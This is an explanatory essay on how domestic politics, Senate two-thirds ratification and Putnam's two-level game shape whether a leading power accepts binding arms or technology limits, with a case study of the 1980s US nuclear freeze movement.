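# Public Opinion, Treaty Ratification and Whether a Leading Power Will Accept Binding Limits

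## Who in a leading power can accept or refuse a binding limit?

States sometimes agree to limit a technology they could otherwise develop freely. The United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missile launchers in 1972, and people now propose comparable limits on artificial intelligence. A limit is binding when a state has a legal duty to keep it, whether under a treaty, another international agreement or its own statute. Governments also make promises without legal force, which can matter, but a government can drop them without breaking any law.

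The leading power is the state that is ahead in the technology. It is especially hard to persuade to accept a limit because it keeps its lead, at least for a while, under the no-agreement outcome, which is what each side has if talks or ratification fail. Suppose one state has 100 missiles and its rival has 60. If the talks collapse, the first state still has 40 more. Under a common ceiling of 60, it would have to give up those 40 missiles, while the rival would give up none. The leader would much prefer a freeze at current numbers, but a freeze would hold the rival in second place, so the rival has reason to refuse it.

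People inside a leading power disagree about how long its position will stay comfortable, whether the rival will catch up, and whether the race is dangerous or ruinously expensive for both sides. If the rival does catch up, the leader would have done better to settle while it was ahead. Hawks are politicians who put more weight on military advantage over a rival, while doves are readier to cut arms and compromise. It matters a good deal which offices each group holds, because several people can refuse a binding limit.

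### Demanding, approving and imposing

Domestic politics can affect binding limits in three ways. Voters, protest movements and legislators can press the government to open talks on a limit or to offer more in them. Legislators can approve or refuse a limit that negotiators have agreed. Congress can also impose a limit by statute, with or without another state's agreement.

A movement needs different kinds of strength to get a president to negotiate a limit and to get the resulting agreement approved. No rule fixes how many people must demand a limit before a president has to respond, so much depends on salience, meaning how much an issue weighs with voters when they judge politicians. If 70 percent of a senator's constituents favour a treaty but almost none of them would change their vote over it, the senator can oppose it at little risk. Approval, by contrast, has a fixed and very high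 threshold in the United States, so a movement could be strong enough to make a president negotiate and still be far short of the votes needed to approve the agreement.

### How the United States makes a treaty

The Constitution lets the president make treaties "by and with the Advice and Consent of the Senate", provided that two-thirds of the senators present agree. The drafters settled on this late in the 1787 Convention. By the U.S. Senate's account, a committee proposed on 4 September that the president and the Senate share the power. The delegates unanimously approved the idea three days later and then added the two-thirds requirement.

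The executive branch negotiates treaties. The legislative attorney Stephen Mulligan recounts in *International Law and Agreements* (2023) that presidents soon stopped asking for the Senate's advice during talks. The Supreme Court has since described negotiation as the president's power alone. The president or another official signs the finished text, but for most modern treaties signature does not bring the limit into force. The president must first send the treaty to the Senate, a step called transmittal, and can put that off for years.

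*Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, describes the next steps. The Senate refers the treaty to its Foreign Relations Committee, which can report it favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or do nothing. If the committee reports the treaty, the majority leader moves to bring it to the floor. Senators may then propose changes to the text. After that they take up a resolution of ratification, which gives the Senate's consent, and they may attach conditions to it. Senators often agree to skip the debate on the text and go straight to the resolution.

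Changing the text and attaching a condition have very different consequences. If the Senate changes the text, the president has to reopen negotiations with the other side, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) explains. Conditions leave the text alone, and they come under several names:

- A reservation changes what the United States itself must do. When the Senate consented to a treaty restricting incendiary weapons, it reserved a right to use them where that would reduce civilian casualties.
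- An understanding records how the United States reads a term, without changing the obligation.
- A declaration states the Senate's view on a policy question that the treaty raises.
- Other conditions tell the president to do something, such as certify a fact or report to a committee.

For New START, the American–Russian nuclear treaty of 2010, the Senate committee reported a resolution with 10 conditions, 3 understandings and 13 declarations, according to the U.S. Senate's *Treaties with Floor Status Actions in the Current Congress*. Each proposed condition needs only a simple majority on the floor, so a majority too small to approve a treaty can still attach terms that the president or the other state will not accept.

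If the final vote succeeds, the treaty goes back to the president. In the narrow sense, it is the president who ratifies a treaty, although people often say the Senate does. The president signs a formal instrument and exchanges it with the other party or deposits it with an agreed body. Ratifying the treaty means accepting the Senate's conditions, and the president can still decline to ratify it. According to an account on the U.S. Senate's website, the Senate's action is necessary for ratification but not sufficient.

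### Sixty-seven and thirty-four

The U.S. Senate can approve a treaty only if at least two-thirds of the senators voting support it. When all 100 vote, 67 must approve a treaty and 34 can block it. Absences lower the number required. In December 2012, the Senate voted 61 to 38 for a convention on the rights of people with disabilities, but the treaty failed because it needed 66 of the 99 votes cast.

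If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes. The pivotal senator is therefore the 67th most favourable to the treaty, and winning over the 51st or 60th is not enough. Republicans hold 53 seats in 2026, so even a treaty that every Republican supported would need 14 more votes. The outcome also need not match national opinion, because the 34 senators needed to block a treaty can come from just 17 states, however few people live in them.

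Senators can also debate a treaty at length, as they can a bill, and closing debate over their objections (a procedure called cloture) takes 60 votes. A treaty with 67 firm supporters can clear that threshold, but the process takes days of floor time, including up to 30 hours after the cloture vote, and Senate leaders usually want that time for other business.

### Years without a vote

The Senate rarely votes a treaty down. Much more often, it doesn't vote on it at all. Unlike a bill, a treaty doesn't die when a two-year Congress ends, but stays before the Senate until senators dispose of it or agree to send it back to the president. If the Senate Foreign Relations Committee has reported a treaty and the Senate runs out of time to act, the committee has to report it again in the next Congress. The committee's web page on a labour treaty, *Convention No. 87 Concerning Freedom of Association*,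 gives the date of the last action as 27 August 1949.

That case is extreme, but delays vary widely. *An opportunity cost theory of US treaty behavior*, a statistical study with data up to 2011, covers 352 multilateral treaties that the United States signed after 1945 and that were still in process after 1967. Presidents had sent 320 of them to the Senate, and 268 of the 352, about three-quarters, had been ratified. Presidents took under two years on average to send a treaty to the Senate, and 43 years at most. Ratification took about two years on average and 41 at most.

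Opposition explains part of this. Treaties waited about two and a half years longer for Senate consent when the chair of the Foreign Relations Committee was one standard deviation more conservative. But some treaties stalled even with 67 likely votes and the chair's support. *An opportunity cost theory of US treaty behavior* argues that this happens because floor time is scarce and treaties win politicians very little. "Treaties don't have a constituency," a State Department treaty official said in an interview for the study. A few determined opponents can therefore hold up a treaty they could never defeat by threatening a long debate. Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican, complained in 2009 that treaties in practice needed nearly unanimous support.

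This account implies, oddly, that presidents with more allies in Congress will send treaties to the Senate more slowly, and the data partly support this. When the president's party held about eight percentage points more seats, the delay was about a quarter, or roughly a year, longer. Presumably such presidents would rather use their votes on something like health care. The Senate also moved faster in the last year of a president's second term, when there was less domestic legislation to pass, but the data contain only three such years, and in one of them a single committee staff member had decided to clear the backlog. A more serious limitation for arms control is that the study leaves out treaties between two countries, which include the main nuclear agreements with Moscow. Presidents may give those a priority that few treaties in the study ever had.

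The U.S. Senate can approve a treaty quickly. In 2022 its Foreign Relations Committee reported the protocols admitting Finland and Sweden to NATO on 20 July, and the full Senate approved them by 95 to 1 on 3 August.

### Other legal forms

Commentators whom Mulligan cites estimate that more than 90 percent of American international agreements are executive agreements, which the president makes without the two-thirds Senate vote that American law requires for a treaty. They bind the United States under international law just as a treaty does. The source of the president's authority to make them varies.

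Congress can authorize an international agreement by ordinary statute, either before or after it is negotiated. Most of the well-known examples are trade agreements, such as the North American Free Trade Agreement of 1992, but Congress also approved the first agreement limiting American and Soviet strategic missiles this way, as a five-year stopgap in 1972. An earlier treaty can also supply the authority, for instance by providing for further agreements on a military base. Without a statute or treaty, the president can rely on constitutional powers, as with the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. The legal basis for such an agreement is strong when the Constitution clearly gives the matter to the president, but weak when it does not and Congress objects.

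| Legal form | What it takes | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president, and two-thirds of the senators voting | The president; the committee or the majority leader, by not acting; 34 senators out of 100 |
| Agreement with approval by statute | The president, a majority in each house, and usually 60 senators to end debate | The president; a majority of the House; usually 41 senators |
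| Agreement under an earlier treaty | The president, within the powers that the treaty gives | The president; objectors have an opening if the treaty's wording is doubtful |
| Agreement on the president's own authority | The president | The president; possibly Congress and the courts, where the president's power is unclear |
| Domestic statute without any agreement | A majority in each house, usually 60 senators to end debate, and the president's signature | A majority of the House; usually 41 senators; the president by veto, unless two-thirds of both houses override it |

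The president and Congress mostly settle which form an international agreement takes by bargaining. The State Department lists eight factors to weigh, including the risks to the nation as a whole, past practice with similar agreements and the preference of Congress. Courts have given little guidance. No court has held that executive agreements can replace treaties in every case, and when opponents challenged the North American trade agreement for bypassing the Senate, an appeals court called the choice of form a political question that judges should not answer.

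The rule is firmer for weapons. A federal statute, as published by GovInfo, bars officials from using any Act to commit the country to limit its forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" unless they do so by treaty or Congress passes further legislation to authorise it. That makes it very hard for a president to accept a serious arms limit alone. The Senate has tried to rule out the legislative route. When it consented to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 1991 and to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it declared that it would consider militarily significant limits only as treaties. The executive branch has taken a broader view of what Congress can do. A Justice Department opinion, reproduced by the Medical and Public Health Law Site, concludes that Congress can by statute authorise the president to change American obligations even under an existing arms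 control treaty. Whichever route a president prefers, senators who expect to lose influence will probably contest the route as well as the limit.

A domestic statute avoids that dispute because there is no foreign party and no agreement to classify. Congress can forbid an activity or refuse to fund it. The prohibition binds everyone under American law, but not the rival, until a later Congress repeals it. A leading power that limits itself this way is certain to give up some of its advantage and has to hope that the other side follows.

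## How do domestic constraints change what a government can negotiate?

A president who needs 67 senators to approve a treaty has to think about them before the talks begin. So does the other government, which has little reason to make concessions for a treaty that the Senate will reject. Most later work on this problem builds on the theory in Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), which describes international negotiation as a two-level game in which each government bargains with the other state and with its own domestic groups at the same time.

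Putnam pictured each leader negotiating at two tables. Foreign leaders sit across the international table, and party leaders, legislators, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers sit around the domestic one. Conceding territory or raising energy prices can be sensible at one table and disastrous at the other. Leaders can describe a deal somewhat differently to each audience, but they can't credibly tell one that energy prices will rise and the other that they won't.

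### The Bonn summit

Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. The United States wanted Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies to help the West recover from the first oil shock. The Germans and Japanese protested that careful economic managers shouldn't have to rescue spendthrifts, and the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, led complaints about American oil imports. In the final deal, Schmidt promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national output, Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda of Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. Their governments carried out nearly all of the deal.

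According to Putnam, foreign pressure worked because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what other governments were demanding. Officials in Schmidt's own office favoured a stimulus but had little hope of overcoming the Finance Ministry, a coalition partner and the central bank. Schmidt acted reluctant in public, but his closest advisers suspected that he "let himself be pushed". An official in Japan's Finance Ministry, which lost the argument there, attributed the result 70 percent to foreign pressure and 30 percent to internal politics. American negotiators sometimes invited their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder on oil imports.

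Putnam admits that it is hard to establish what the three governments would have done without the summit, but the American case supports his argument. Congress blocked the decontrol of oil prices under Nixon, Ford and Carter, and Carter finally lifted the controls gradually by administrative action. People on both sides of the debate within his administration agreed that the Bonn promise had been central to his decision.

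### The win-set

Putnam splits a negotiation into two stages. Negotiators reach a tentative agreement, and then each side's constituents decide whether to ratify it. He uses "ratification" for any domestic approval an agreement needs, formal or informal, so ratification fails if a government promises its creditors austerity and the trade unions refuse to cooperate. In practice the stages overlap, because negotiators consult people at home in advance and try to guess what they will accept. Talks can collapse simply because everyone expects a rejection.

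A government's win-set is all the agreements that would win domestic approval in a yes-or-no vote. Changing the text would reopen the talks, so legislators must choose between the agreement as it stands and no agreement, even if they can imagine a better agreement. A deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap, and larger win-sets are more likely to overlap. Before the Falklands war, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but one government or the other rejected each of them for domestic reasons.

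Suppose a scale measures how much an agreement restrains the leading power, from 0 (the status quo) to 100. Each senator has an ideal point on the scale and dislikes an agreement more the further it is from that point. A senator whose ideal is 30 would accept an agreement at 59, which is 29 points too strict, because the status quo is 30 points too lax. The same senator would reject an agreement at 61. In general, a senator with ideal point *x* accepts any agreement below 2*x*. Suppose also that the rival will not sign an agreement below 40.

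If senators are ranked from most to least favourable to restraint, the 51st is pivotal when a simple majority can approve the agreement. With an ideal of 35, that senator accepts anything below 70, so the two governments can settle anywhere from 40 to 70. Under the two-thirds rule, the 67th senator is pivotal. If that senator's ideal is 22, the Senate will approve only agreements below 44, and the range shrinks to 40 to 44. If the ideal falls to 18, the Senate will approve only agreements below 36, so no deal is possible, even though a majority of senators would still vote for one at 60.

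Suppose public opinion then moves every senator's ideal 5 points towards restraint. If the 67th senator's ideal was 18, which made a deal impossible, it is now 23, and the governments can settle between 40 and 46. If it was 22, it is now 27, and the most the rival can ask for rises from 44 to almost 54.

| Vote needed | Pivotal senator's ideal | Senate approves | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
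| Simple majority | 35 | Below 70 | 40 to 70 |
| Two-thirds | 22 | Below 44 | 40 to 44 |
| Two-thirds | 18 | Below 36 | None |
| Two-thirds, after a 5-point shift from 18 | 23 | Below 46 | 40 to 46 |
| Two-thirds, after a 5-point shift from 22 | 27 | Below 54 | 40 to 54 |

The shift in opinion makes agreement more likely and lets the rival ask for more. Whether the rival gets more depends on how the two sides bargain within the range of possible deals, which the example leaves open. Formal models assume a "bargaining solution", a mathematical rule that picks one of those deals. Butler (2004), in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table*, compared three such rules and found that they predict different amounts of compromise. The predictions also depend on how fast a negotiator's dissatisfaction grows as a deal moves away from their ideal.

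If the two sides split the difference, a shift in the pivotal senator's ideal from 22 to 27 moves the deal from 42 to 47. The leading power accepts more restraint, but the senator is no worse off. The deal is still 20 points from the senator's ideal, while the status quo is now 27 points away instead of 22, so by the senator's own standards the treaty beats no agreement by 7 points instead of 2. For a hawkish official whose ideal stayed at 15, the new deal is worse. Hawks who complain that public opinion has weakened the country's bargaining position may therefore be right about the bargaining while speaking only for people who never wanted much restraint.

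### Promises that a leader cannot keep

Governments break agreements for two reasons. Leaders may cheat because cheating is in their interest, which is the problem most theories of international cooperation address. Or they may want to keep a promise but fail to win approval for it at home, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to go along. Similarly, Prime Minister Sato of Japan could not keep a promise about textiles that he had made to President Nixon.

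At Bonn, the negotiators worried much more about whether Carter could deliver what he promised than about whether he would cheat. The Germans and Japanese enacted their parts of the package more than six months before he acted on oil prices, even though the agreement gave them no protection if he reneged. Carter's difficulty was persuading Schmidt both that domestic politics tightly limited what he could promise and that he could deliver what he did promise. He sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn before the summit to help make the case. Schmidt came to believe that immediate decontrol of oil prices was politically impossible but that decontrol by 1981 was feasible.

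In Putnam's theory, negotiators sign a treaty that later fails ratification only if at least one of them misjudges what a legislature will accept. Suppose a president believes that the 67th senator's ideal is 22 and signs a treaty at 42. If the senator's ideal is really 20.5, the Senate will reject anything at 41 or above, so this treaty fails even though one at 40 would have passed. Such mistakes are easy to make, and Putnam found that the Bonn negotiators were usually wrong about domestic politics in the other countries.

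A foreign government that thinks the Senate may reject a treaty will also want better terms to make up for the risk, and it has reason to exaggerate its doubts. A leader who changes their mind about a treaty can blame the legislature and present a voluntary defection as an involuntary one. The high American threshold for ratification makes involuntary defection more likely, and Putnam thought it made other governments warier of dealing with the United States.

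### Weakness at home as strength abroad

A small win-set gives a negotiator an advantage, as the economist Thomas Schelling had pointed out three decades earlier in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He imagined a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him if he says $16,000 is his limit. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet can only take $16,000 or lose the sale.

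Schelling thought that a negotiator gains bargaining power from being tightly constrained at home, a claim political scientists now call the Schelling conjecture. If Congress has fixed the American position by law and will not meet again in time to change it, American negotiators cannot give way, and their counterparts can see this. Leaders can also constrain themselves by making public statements that stir up opinion against any concession.

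American officials cited the need for Senate approval to resist concessions in the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s. According to an account that Putnam quotes, the secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Carter wrote to Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would seriously threaten ratification. Torrijos had a similar advantage, because the Americans feared that delay would endanger his position and doubted they could deal with a successor.

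Schelling warned that talks fail if both sides tie their own hands to incompatible positions. The example with 100 senators shows the same risk. Moving from a majority to a two-thirds rule cuts what the rival can ask for from 70 to 44, which helps the leading power if it still gets a deal. But under the two-thirds rule, a slightly more hawkish Senate would leave no possible deal. The other side can also bypass the negotiator. Schelling observed that the seller of the house could find the person who took the bet and pay for the buyer's release. Similarly, foreign diplomats can lobby senators during a treaty negotiation.

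### How far the Schelling conjecture holds

Later scholars used mathematical models to work out when the conjecture is true. Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, modelled an executive who negotiates a trade agreement and a legislature that has to approve it. In their model, a hawkish (protectionist) legislature helps the executive win concessions from the foreign country, but only if it is not too hawkish.

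They then added an election, so that the executive could no longer predict the legislature's preferences accurately. In this version, the more the executive and the legislature disagree, the more likely ratification is to fail and the less influence the executive has over the foreign country. This result counts strongly against relying on the Schelling tactic, because presidents who negotiate arms treaties usually are uncertain about the Senate. Talks can last for years, and a third of the Senate faces election every two years.

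In *Strategic Ratification*, Humphreys defends the conjecture by changing an assumption. In Putnam's account, legislators accept any agreement they prefer to the status quo. A small win-set then rules out some bad agreements but can also rule out good ones, so it can help or hurt either negotiator. Humphreys points out that negotiators often return to the table after a legislature rejects an agreement. Legislators who expect this may turn down an acceptable agreement to get a better one.

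In his model, two negotiators take turns making offers, and a third player, the ratifier, must approve any deal they reach. All three would rather have a given deal now than later, but some are more patient than others. He finds that a patient ratifier who shares some of one negotiator's interests usually helps that negotiator, even when every possible deal is better for the ratifier than the status quo. In Putnam's version, such a ratifier would have no effect.

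A patient ratifier can greatly increase a negotiator's share. Suppose two negotiators are dividing a dollar, and each values a deal in the next round at 90 percent of the same deal now. By Humphreys's formula, the negotiator who moves first offers the other about 47 cents. If the first negotiator has a ratifier who receives a small part of that negotiator's share and values a deal in the next round at 99 percent of the same deal now, the offer falls to about 8 cents. The other negotiator is in effect bargaining with the ratifier, who is more willing to wait. If the ratifier gets nothing from the division, or is less patient than the negotiator, the offer stays at 47 cents.

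Humphreys also finds that the effect of a ratifier depends on what the ratifier and the negotiator disagree about. A president gains from senators who are tougher than the president on the question that divides the two countries. If senators instead care about a matter on which the two governments agree, the foreign government can win them over with concessions there that are worth nothing to the president. A ratifier can even make both negotiators worse off. In one of his examples, both negotiators are very impatient and the ratifier is very patient. When one negotiator changes an offer to satisfy the ratifier, that negotiator's payoff drops from 10 to 9.7 and the other's drops from 9 to 8.3.

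For a leading power, the most important assumption in this model is that failing to agree is the worst outcome for every player, including the ratifier. Humphreys says his results apply where bargaining failure is harmful. Many senators in a state that is comfortably ahead would not think it harmful. They can reject a treaty because they prefer the status quo, even with no hope of a better one. A hawkish legislature is most likely to prevent agreement altogether in this situation.

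### What makes a win-set larger or smaller

Putnam names three influences on the size of a win-set: the preferences and coalitions of domestic groups, the country's political institutions, and the negotiators' own strategies. The first includes how much people expect to lose without an agreement. The less they expect to lose, the fewer agreements they will accept. Putnam therefore expected self-sufficient countries like the United States to have smaller win-sets, make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains.

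A technological lead has a similar effect. In the numerical example, a senator with an ideal of 22 saw the status quo as 22 points away from it. If the senator decides that keeping the lead makes the status quo 4 points more attractive, the senator will accept only agreements within 18 points of the ideal, or below 40, and no deal is possible. Fear of the race has the opposite effect. If the senator with an ideal of 18 decides that the race is more dangerous than it seemed, and that having no agreement is therefore 10 points worse, the highest agreement the senator will accept rises from 36 to 46, the same gain as from a 5-point shift in the senator's ideal. A campaign for limits can therefore succeed by making people afraid of the race, even if they like the limits no better than before.

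Whether division at home makes a deal harder or easier also depends on what people disagree about. On some issues they mostly want the same thing and differ over how much to risk for it. Putnam puts the nuclear arms talks of the 1970s in this group, because hardly anyone in the United States would complain that a treaty cut Soviet weapons too deeply. On such issues, a better deal abroad wins more votes at home, and strong opposition from hawks makes agreement harder. On other issues people want different things, as at Bonn, where many Germans wanted the stimulus that foreigners were demanding. Division at home can then make a deal easier, because each government has quiet allies in the other country.

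The success at Bonn is therefore a doubtful guide to arms control. It is a better guide if a sizeable group in the leading power already wants restraint for its own reasons, perhaps because the technology frightens them or costs too much. Much like the German officials who wanted a stimulus anyway, they can use the rival's demands as an argument against their own government's hawks.

Public attention can change who takes part in the decision. Putnam argues that it often brings in people who are less worried about having no agreement, which shrinks the win-set, the range of agreements that could win domestic approval. This seems to have happened over the Panama Canal, where publicity left negotiators on both sides with less room to compromise. This effect helps explain why diplomats like secrecy. Woodrow Wilson instead expected publicity to help when he toured the United States in 1919 to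 rally support for the Versailles Treaty, but the Senate rejected it. A protest movement also risks rousing its opponents along with its supporters.

Institutions determine how many people have to agree. The two-thirds rule is Putnam's leading example, but party discipline matters too, since a leader whose party votes together can count on support for a wider range of agreements. Rulers who can ignore domestic opinion have larger win-sets still. They can reach agreements more easily, but they are less convincing when they claim that people at home won't allow a concession. Governments sometimes change the rules to reassure their partners. After Congress refused to abolish the American Selling Price, a 1974 trade law guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on future trade agreements.

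Negotiators can also enlarge their own win-sets. A popular leader can often win over doubtful supporters. Leaders can also offer side payments, which are concessions on other matters in return for support. Carter's White House offered wavering senators public works projects and other inducements to vote for the Panama Canal Treaty. Putnam advises aiming such offers at people who might change their vote, since even a benefit for the whole country doesn't help ratification if it goes to people who have already made up their minds. Later researchers have studied why some presidents have to offer more than others to win support for arms control.

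Some tactics that help in international negotiations cause problems at home later. A president who warns of a "missile gap" to look resolute abroad may convince voters that the country is behind, and then have trouble persuading them to accept a compromise. Preparing voters for a compromise in advance weakens the president's position in the negotiations, because the other side can see it happening.

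### Pressure from abroad

Foreign governments can change opinion inside a country, an effect that Putnam calls reverberation. At Bonn it gave the advantage to groups that had been losing the domestic argument. One German said he began to support a stimulus late, when even the cautious Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central bankers, supported it. People may also give way to foreign pressure because they depend on good relations with the countries applying it.

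Foreign pressure can also cause a backlash, especially when people regard the foreign government as an adversary. Putnam thought backlashes were less common than helpful effects, but mainly because foreigners keep quiet when they expect a backlash. He also thought persuasion from abroad worked best between friendly countries and on economic questions. A leading power and its rival are in nearly the opposite situation. If the rival publicly demands limits, it may well discredit the people inside the leading power who also want them. An ally can probably make the argument with less risk.

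### When voters want a limit more than their leader does

Most of this theory assumes that a leader wants a deal and must persuade reluctant constituents. Putnam also considered leaders who are less keen than their constituents. He estimated that perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate in 1919 would have accepted the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, and that Britain and France would have accepted them too. Wilson rejected the reservations, so there was no agreement. Because the chief negotiator can veto a deal, a treaty that 67 senators would approve still needs the president's support.

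Public pressure can make it harder for a leader to veto a deal. If voters will punish a leader for rejecting an acceptable deal, and the other side knows it, the other side can hold out for more. Putnam thought that discontent over the Vietnam War affected the terms the United States obtained in Paris in this way. Opponents of a protest movement can likewise argue that its demands for restraint show the rival that it need only wait. In this argument doves at home weaken the negotiator, which reverses the Schelling conjecture that hawks at home would strengthen one.

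The argument holds in fewer circumstances than its supporters tend to assume. Where the 67th senator's ideal was 18, no deal was possible, so a shift towards restraint could not have worsened the leading power's terms. Where the ideal was 22, a deal was already possible, and the shift gave the rival room to ask for 10 points more. The argument is therefore strongest when ratification is already likely, but a movement usually has most to complain about when ratification is not likely.

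It also matters whom the movement persuades. If it moves only the 50 senators who are already most sympathetic, the 67th senator's position stays at 22, so the Senate still rejects anything at 44 or above, and the president can truthfully tell the rival so. The movement may have pushed the president into talks without enabling the rival to get more in a treaty. But if the president can make the agreement without 67 Senate votes, the Senate's limit no longer protects against the rival's demands.

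Elections put pressure on leaders even when an agreement doesn't need formal ratification. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) argues that formal ratification is rare and that leaders mainly worry about whether voters will keep them in office. This argument fits most American agreements better than it fits serious arms limits, which a president can rarely accept alone.

*Re-election and Renegotiation* models a government that may lose office while it is still negotiating. Any agreement it makes becomes the starting point for talks with its successor. In the model, the threat of replacement makes success more likely under some conditions and causes failure under others. A rival that expects a hawk to win the next election has a reason to settle with the current president on modest terms. If it expects the protest movement's candidate to win, it may prefer to wait.

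## Did the nuclear freeze movement change American policy?

In the early 1980s a mass movement in the United States demanded that both superpowers stop adding to their nuclear arsenals. Most Americans told pollsters they agreed. President Ronald Reagan, who took office in January 1981, consistently opposed a freeze, and his government never negotiated one. But in 1987 he signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of nuclear missiles, and historians still disagree about how much the protests contributed.

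### A halt on both sides

The campaign began with Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher. In December 1979 she spoke to a national meeting of peace activists who were campaigning for the United States to unilaterally stop building nuclear weapons. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she advised them to ask the Soviet Union to stop as well, and said the great majority of Americans would then agree.

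Forsberg's institute and three peace organisations published her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* in April 1980. Its central demand was an "immediate, mutual freeze on all further testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons" (quoted in Santese, *The SDI*, 2023). The freeze would also cover missiles and new aircraft built mainly to deliver them. Each side would keep its existing weapons, and cuts could follow.

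Forsberg and another activist, George Sommaripa, wrote a strategy for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would first unite the peace organisations, then win over large interest groups, then persuade "Middle America" through public education, and only then take the issue into elections. Forsberg thought that no major disarmament effort could succeed without the support of middle-of-the-road citizens. She was probably right, since a freeze treaty would have needed the votes of 67 senators.

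Americans disagreed about which superpower was ahead, and therefore about which one a freeze would favour. Lowenthal and Freedman (1982), in *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, credited the United States with more warheads and more accurate land-based missiles, and the Soviet Union with more launchers, missiles that could carry heavier loads, and a newer force. Supporters of the freeze concluded that the two sides were roughly equal and that this was a good moment to stop. Reagan concluded that the Soviet Union was ahead and that a freeze would keep it there. He could therefore oppose the limit on the grounds that the United States was not the leading power.

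Forsberg maintained that each country could detect cheating on a freeze with the means it already had, and more easily than it could under the earlier missile agreements. Lowenthal and Freedman were less confident. New deployments and full missile tests were fairly easy to observe from outside, but factory production and tests of single components were not. Inspectors on the ground might have detected these, but Soviet leaders had often refused to admit inspectors.

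### How the campaign grew

Some activists didn't wait for the strategy and put a freeze resolution on the November 1980 ballot in western Massachusetts, to the dismay of the movement's leaders. It won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. Maar points out in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities that Reagan carried the same day. The campaign held its first national conference in March 1981, then set up its headquarters in St. Louis to avoid looking like an East Coast peace group.

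The movement grew very fast after that. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. On 12 June nearly a million people rallied in New York, the largest political demonstration in American history up to then. The campaign delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions at the United Nations. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils and at least one house of the legislature in 23 states had endorsed the proposal.

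Reagan's own statements and policies led many people to join the freeze movement. In October 1981 he said that a nuclear war might stay limited, apparently to Europe, and by the spring of 1982 he had still not opened talks on long-range weapons. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace*, cites the recession as another cause. Reagan planned to raise annual defence spending from $162 billion to $343 billion in five years while cutting social programmes, and unemployment reached 10.8 percent at the end of 1982. Many people who joined the movement were probably objecting to all of this at once, which made it large but meant it could lose support if the economy or Reagan's behaviour changed.

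### What the polls and ballots measured

In June 1981, before most Americans had heard of the campaign, 72 percent of respondents to a Gallup poll favoured a US–Soviet agreement "not to build any more nuclear weapons in the future". A *Newsweek* poll in March 1982 found 60 percent for a freeze, although 43 percent of respondents did not know the campaign existed. An NBC and Associated Press poll the next month put support for a bilateral freeze at 74 percent. Five polls in 1983 averaged 72 percent for and 20 percent against, almost exactly the same as the average of six polls in 1982.

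These figures suggest that the movement did not create the majority. It found one that already existed and gave it something to do.

Ballot measures were a harder test than polls because voters heard the case against a freeze before they decided. Wisconsin voted in September 1982 and nine other states in November, and only Arizona rejected the freeze. The measure also passed in the District of Columbia and in 34 of the 37 cities and counties that voted on it. By the campaign's figures, which Santese reports, about 11.6 million people voted yes and 7.9 million no, which put support at 60 percent, 12 points lower than in the polls. In California, where the actor Charlton Heston appeared in advertisements against the measure, it passed by only 52 to 48 percent. The gap between the polls and the votes is what one would expect if some of the support in the polls was weak, but it is only rough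 evidence because the places that voted were not a representative sample of the country.

None of these votes had any legal force over foreign policy. They mattered because politicians could use them to judge their prospects at the next election. In April 1982 the Federation of American Scientists expected the freeze to work like the anti-abortion movement, with voters punishing legislators who stood in the way. But California voters approved the freeze and also elected Pete Wilson, a Republican who opposed it, to the U.S. Senate. Nationally, by Peterson's count, voters removed 26 House members who had tended to support Reagan, but the recession alone could explain those losses.

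### A resolution that more people could vote for

Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution on 10 March 1982. It was already milder than Forsberg's *Call*, since she wanted the superpowers to adopt a freeze immediately and the senators wanted them to "decide when and how" to achieve one. Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner offered a rival resolution that delayed a freeze until both sides had cut their forces to equal levels. Reagan endorsed the Jackson–Warner version, so a nervous legislator could now support both a freeze and the president.

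| Date | Where | What the majority supported | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June 1982 | Senate Foreign Relations Committee | Reagan's plan for reductions, with no mention of a freeze | 12–5 |
| 23 June 1982 | House Foreign Affairs Committee | A freeze, followed by reductions | 28–8 |
| 5 August 1982 | House | Replacing that text with reductions first and a freeze afterwards | 204–202 |
| 4 May 1983 | House | A freeze resolution with many qualifications | 278–149 |
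| 31 October 1983 | Senate | Setting aside Kennedy's freeze amendment | 58–40 |

Mackay reports in *The nuclear freeze resolution* that the House took 42 hours of debate over six days to pass the resolution in May 1983, but considers the result purely symbolic. The resolution was full of exceptions. The summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983) shows that the United States could go on modernising and deploying weapons until it and the Soviet Union had ratified an agreement. Even under a freeze, each side could replace old weapons one for one with new ones of the same type. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported a late change under which a freeze would lapse unless reductions followed within a set time. Reagan called the final text "greatly improved" in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983), but still refused to support it.

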